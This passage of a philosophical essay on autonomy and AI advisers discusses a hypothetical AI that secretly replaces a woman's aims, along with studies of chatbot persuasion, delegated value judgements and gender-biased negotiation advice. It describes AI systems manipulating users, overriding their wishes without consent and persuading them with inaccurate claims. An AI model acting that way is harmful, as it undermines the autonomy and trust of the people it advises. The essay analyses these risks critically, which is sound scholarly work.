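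Daventry's distinction shows that a content test need not imply a right to interfere. It is less effective against Khader's practical worry, because officials and relatives may ignore it. Khader quotes a 2018 collection on autonomy, whose editors observe that some people infer from relational theories that women's "bad" choices need not be respected. This is a reason to be careful about announcing that someone's aims are not autonomous, but it doesn't show that the judgement is false.

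### Replacing Ana's aims without asking

Daventry's reply addresses interference that someone might excuse on the grounds that a person lacks autonomy. A further argument, original to this reference, concerns interference that would supposedly give a person autonomy.

Change Ana's history a little. Before she consults any adviser, she thinks for a long time and decides to serve her brother because that is a woman's place. A wise AI adviser, which is never mistaken about which aims are worthwhile, then replaces this wish overnight with a wish to restore the wetland. It doesn't ask her, because it knows that she would refuse. Now suppose that correct content is *sufficient* for autonomy as well as necessary:

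1. Ana's old aim had incorrect content, so it was not her own.
2. Her new aim has correct content, so it is her own.
3. Other things being equal, a person is more autonomous when more of her important aims are her own.
4. So the adviser made Ana more autonomous by replacing her aim without asking.

This conclusion can't be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes autonomy as living by motives that are "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces", and it is hard to think of a clearer example of such a product than a wish that someone installed overnight. If the adviser dealt with all of Ana's other mistaken aims in the same way, then by the same reasoning she would be fully autonomous without having decided anything.

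The first two steps are a problem even if a theorist rejects the third and makes claims only about single aims, because they imply that the aim Ana woke up with is hers and the one she had thought through was not. The theorist might instead accept the conclusion and say that the adviser wronged Ana in some other way, such as by trespassing on her mind. That is possible, but people usually object to that kind of trespass because it takes away control over one's own life, and on this theory it gave Ana more control. Daventry's distinction doesn't help either. If replacing people's aims makes them more autonomous, anyone who values autonomy has a reason to replace them, even if something else outweighs that reason.

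The table shows how the overnight change looks on different theories.

| What autonomy requires | Ana's old aim | Her new aim | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct content, and nothing else | Not her own | Her own | She gains autonomy. |
| Correct content and an acceptable history | Not her own | Not her own | She neither gains nor loses. |
| An acceptable history, whatever the content | Her own | Not her own | She loses autonomy. |
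| Self-respect and an acceptable history | Her own, if she respects herself | Not her own | She loses autonomy, if she had it. |
| Present endorsement alone, as for Frankfurt | Her own | Her own, if she endorses it | She neither gains nor loses. |

The argument refutes only the theory in the first row, which probably nobody holds, despite the encyclopedia's "if and only if".

Theories in the second row can avoid this problem, but with difficulty. On these theories, neither aim is Ana's own, so the adviser didn't take away any self-government. But Ana had decided how to live, and the adviser undid that decision. A defender of these theories could say that this damaged Ana's autonomy over her life as a whole. Another option is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree, as Daventry does, and say that the old aim was more autonomous because Ana had thought it through. This works only if the thinking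 counts for more than the content of the aim. If they count equally, each aim passes one of the two tests, and Ana still hasn't lost any autonomy.

Theories of normative competence avoid this problem for a different reason, because giving someone a new aim doesn't give her a new ability. If Ana couldn't see that the norm about a woman's place was false, wanting a wetland won't enable her to see it. If an adviser implanted the ability as well, it wouldn't be absurd to say that she governs herself better than before, as she might after a good education, because she could use the ability to question her new aim too.

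Oshana's theory is about power over one's life, so exchanging one aim for another does not by itself make Ana more autonomous. An adviser that could change her wishes at any time would also have the kind of power over her that Oshana thinks excludes autonomy. But any theory that counts opportunities as part of autonomy faces a related problem when someone replaces a person's options instead of her aims. Khader comes close to raising this problem when she remarks that coercion could enhance autonomy. She also imagines a girl whom sexism has kept out of an advanced maths class, and who takes the class only because she got the room number wrong. Khader argues that, on theories that combine opportunities with reflection, the girl has exercised her autonomy by accident.

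Someone who accepts the rival explanation can describe the overnight replacement more simply. The adviser gave Ana a better life, in which she is her brother's equal, by taking away a decision that was hers. We can then argue about whether the benefit was worth the loss. But the rival explanation cannot account for the covert wetland in the original case. Ana's aim there is good for her and subordinates her to nobody, so anyone who thinks something has gone wrong must be objecting to a loss of autonomy or to how the adviser treated her.

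## How closely do today's AI systems resemble the well-meaning adviser?

Ana's adviser means well, spends a year with her and leaves her with a new aim. In the oppressive versions of the case, it also passes on a norm about women. The case matters more in practice if real AI systems do these things too. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that people often act on a chatbot's suggestions and that chatbots advise women and men differently, but they provide much less evidence about whether chatbots give people lasting new aims.

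### Following a suggestion and acquiring an aim

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

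In the control group, 59.5% of people reported following the advice, so much of the headline result may reflect a general willingness to do what a chatbot suggests, or to tell researchers one has. Still, a difference of 16 points is large for a single conversation, and more than 60% of people reported following advice even when the problem was serious or the advice had major consequences. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more, and the well-meaning adviser works partly by praise.

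But acquiring an aim is a much bigger change than following a suggestion. A man who goes to bed earlier because a chatbot recommended it may have wanted to sleep better for years, in which case the chatbot only told him how. Ana, by contrast, acquires a new aim, which gives her reasons for many later decisions.

Experiments on persuasion come closer in one respect, because they measure changes in what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give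 some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser.

When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about giving. One short conversation evidently does not leave most people with a lasting conviction, let alone a project. Ana's adviser has a year, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI. The researchers also told their models to win people over to an assigned position, so the experiments show how strongly a system can influence people when instructed to persuade them, which may be more than a system designed to help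 would.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of repeated advice at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had information from a survey, and a third had neither. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people more than personalisation did. This fits the idea that a long relationship with an adviser matters in itself. But spending five days on topics assigned by researchers is very different from spending a year deciding what to do with one's life.

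### Handing over value judgements

People could also let an AI decide what matters to them without anyone trying to persuade them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Claude models classified the conversations. When the researchers compared these classifications with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale, so quite a few could still have differed by one level.

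The study distinguishes the potential for distortion from actual distortion. A conversation has *value judgment distortion potential* when the user delegates moral judgements to the AI, for example by regularly asking it whether she is a good person. Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations had severe potential of this kind. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind, including distorted beliefs and actions, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

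To identify actual distortion, the researchers looked for signs such as users regretting that they had listened to the AI. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't change people's values, because the more completely an adviser changes what someone cares about, the less likely she is to complain. Ana, for example, is content with her aim in all four versions, so she would have no regret to express. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are probably a lower bound. They could also examine only single conversations, whereas Ana's aim develops over many.

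Their definition of distortion is close to a content-neutral one, because it depends on whether a judgement is faithful to the person's own values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might unconsciously pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest, or the reverse, and they count either as a distortion. They add that even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering the user if it substitutes its values for hers. A strong substantive theorist would ask which values the AI had substituted.

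Users who gave feedback were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. If a developer trains a system on such ratings, the system may come to take over people's decisions because they like it when it does. This makes the adviser that predicts Ana's approval less fanciful, since nobody would have to design it on purpose. But Christman's tests depend on how a person would feel if they learned how the AI had influenced them, and a thumbs-up shows only that they liked the conversation.

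### Advice that depends on gender

Researchers can test whether a helpful system passes on norms about women by sending it the same request many times and changing only the clue to the user's gender. In one experiment, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) specified the user's persona and asked models what salary the user should propose for junior and senior jobs in Denver. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, also examined what models told people to negotiate for besides salary, such as parental leave or company shares.

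The first study used 6,000 open-ended requests in which the user stated their gender. The models recommended $2,408 more to men on average. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 61% of the mentions of stock options. The second study used 80,000 requests in which only names and pronouns indicated gender, and tested four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All four recommended higher salaries to men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

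The models in the second study also ranked 25 employment terms by priority. Remote work and parental leave showed the largest differences in favour of women, with the odds of a higher ranking more than twice as high for women as for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a traditional breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The models' priorities for men and women followed these associations closely, with a correlation of −0.71. None of the requests mentioned children, family circumstances or what the user wanted.

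So systems designed to help can pass on a norm about what women are for, although it is much milder than the one in Ana's household. Parental leave is reasonable to ask for, and many women want it. The study also measured only the advice, so we don't know how many users would have followed it.

The results combine features of the open and covert households, because the proposal is open but the norm's influence on it is hidden. In the open household, the AI tells Ana that serving her brother is a woman's place, and she can argue with that claim. A woman who asks about a job offer sees a list with remote work near the top, perhaps with a good reason beside it, but doesn't see the list that a man with the same experience would get. The norm's influence can be hidden without anyone intending to hide it. Born and colleagues point out that stereotyped advice is easy to miss because it looks like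 the personal advice the system is supposed to give.

This mixture is more realistic than the open household and harder to judge under these theories. Suppose an AI openly suggests that Ana work part-time and help with her brother's children. Its stated reasons are true, and she likes the idea, but it would have told a man with her history to retrain as an engineer. Ana has no belief about a woman's place, so she would pass a test of her beliefs. Stoljar's 2000 wording of the feminist intuition covers the case, because an oppressive norm has influenced Ana's preference. Stoljar's more careful 2014 wording doesn't, because the norm affected the adviser's choice of suggestion and does not motivate Ana. On Christman's test, the answer depends on how Ana would feel about her plan if she saw the advice meant for the man. She might be furious about the difference and still want to look after the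 children.

### Philosophers on AI and autonomy

Some philosophers have asked whether AI could support relational autonomy instead of threatening it. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that a machine can belong to the network of relations that makes a person autonomous. They imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends. A chatbot could give her information, help her plan her finances and let her think about what she wants.

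They explain such support with a model from decision theory. In their example, a woman who thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems is choosing an insurance plan. She gives each possible outcome a score, called its *utility*, for how much she would like it. A plan's expected utility is the sum of the scores of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

| Plan | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected utility |
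|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 |

By her own scores, she should go without insurance. If an adviser then shows her that her real risk is 60%, the expected utilities become 4.8, 4.4 and 4, so the premium plan is best. The adviser has changed her decision by correcting a belief, without changing what she cares about. Kempt and colleagues think such help supports autonomy if the resulting table better represents the person's underlying values and beliefs. They contrast it with removing options from the table or using incentives to change the scores.

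Ana's covert adviser removes options from her table by selecting what she hears about. Even the open adviser changes her scores, because she comes to value a wetland she had no interest in before. Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether the new scores represent her underlying values, so we can use the model to describe their disagreement about Ana but not to settle it.

Kempt and colleagues see limits to what machines can contribute. A chatbot matches a person's input to patterns in its training data and does not judge her character. It also has no interests of its own and cannot take the blame for a mistake. They conclude that we should not automate our relationships. They are more optimistic about bias, which they expect human design and oversight can correct, and they hope a machine could be a less biased influence on people in oppressive surroundings. Born and colleagues found that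 developers had not corrected bias in four widely used families of models. The pregnant woman's chatbot might still be less biased than her relatives, but she could not easily check.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss *domain-specific autonomy*, or self-government within one area of skill, such as medicine or finance. It requires skilled competence and authentic values about that area. They suggest that a change of values is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They cite a 2023 experiment in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI writing assistant. Participants tended to adopt the assistant's opinion, both in their writing and when asked for their own views afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing views, and 30% noticed when it did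 not.

This condition needs strengthening to exclude the covert wetland case. Ana knows that she has come to care about wetlands, but not how that happened. If awareness of the change is enough, she meets the condition, but if she must also be able to find out its cause, she may not. The stronger condition would be demanding, since few people could say why they came to love music or distrust politicians. A theorist might therefore apply it only where someone else has chosen the influence.

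In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) start from the view that relationships are always forming the self. They argue that generative AI can "intercept" people's initiatives by anticipating them. This could affect what a person produces, the everyday context in which she acts, and her relation to herself, including her desires. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

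They worry about two opposite effects on desire. A system optimised for engagement might keep arousing new desires, whereas an assistant that relied on someone's past behaviour might hold her to the preferences she already had. Ana's case leaves out the second possibility. An assistant that only predicted what she wanted might have spent the year finding vacancies like her old job, and she might never have discovered that she was tired of it. Her aim would then be decades old, but the AI would have helped keep her from reconsidering it. In Mele's terms, she could have developed her old wish autonomously without continuing to hold it autonomously.

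### What the theories would need researchers to measure

The table lists the evidence each kind of theory would need about a person like Ana, and the closest thing these studies measured.

| What matters | What researchers would need to measure | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement (Frankfurt, Friedman) | Whether people approve of the aim after reflecting on it | Users' approval of conversations, in Sharma and colleagues |
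| Attitude to the aim's history (Christman) | Whether people keep the aim after learning how the AI influenced them | None |
| Engagement with other views (Walsh) | Whether people can answer objections, both at first and later | Number of questions and objections in one conversation, in Luettgau and colleagues |
| Self-respect or self-trust (Govier, McLeod, Benson) | Confidence in one's own judgement over months, and for McLeod whether it is justified | Signs of dependence in single conversations, in Sharma and colleagues |
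| Beliefs behind the aim (Charles, Stoljar) | Whether they are true or demeaning, and whether the person could recognise a false norm | Accuracy of the AI's claims, in Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Content of the aim (Hill, Superson) | What people come to want, and whether it ranks them below others | Content of the advice, in Born and colleagues |
| Power over one's life (Oshana) | Money, alternatives and the ability to leave | None |
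| Well-being, on the rival explanation | How people's lives go once they have the aim | Well-being after two to three weeks, in Luettgau and colleagues |

The evidence on beliefs is the most troubling for anyone who thinks open persuasion is safe. In the experiments on political attitudes, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a conversation partner was making things up, since their suspicion that it was doing so had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. An adviser could therefore state all its reasons and still leave Ana with an aim based on false beliefs that she had little chance of spotting.

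At the follow-up, the people who had discussed a personal problem had no higher well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. This result covers one conversation and a few weeks, so it gives little evidence about whether a year spent restoring a wetland would be good for Ana.

Christman's test would be fairly easy to add to studies like these. Akbulut and colleagues already told participants at the end which kind of chatbot they had been using. Researchers could ask people what they had decided, explain how the AI had influenced them, and then ask again. In a study of career advice, they could show a woman the recommendations that the same model gives to a man. Her answer would be better evidence than a philosopher's guess about her reaction, though people may react differently on the day they find out than a month later.

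Self-trust would take longer to study, because researchers would have to measure it before people began using an adviser and again over many months. They would also have to take these measurements before disclosing any covert influence, because a woman who learns that an AI has been steering her may start to doubt her judgement even if the year of advice had left her confidence intact. Comparing her with users the researchers had not yet told would help to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the advice.
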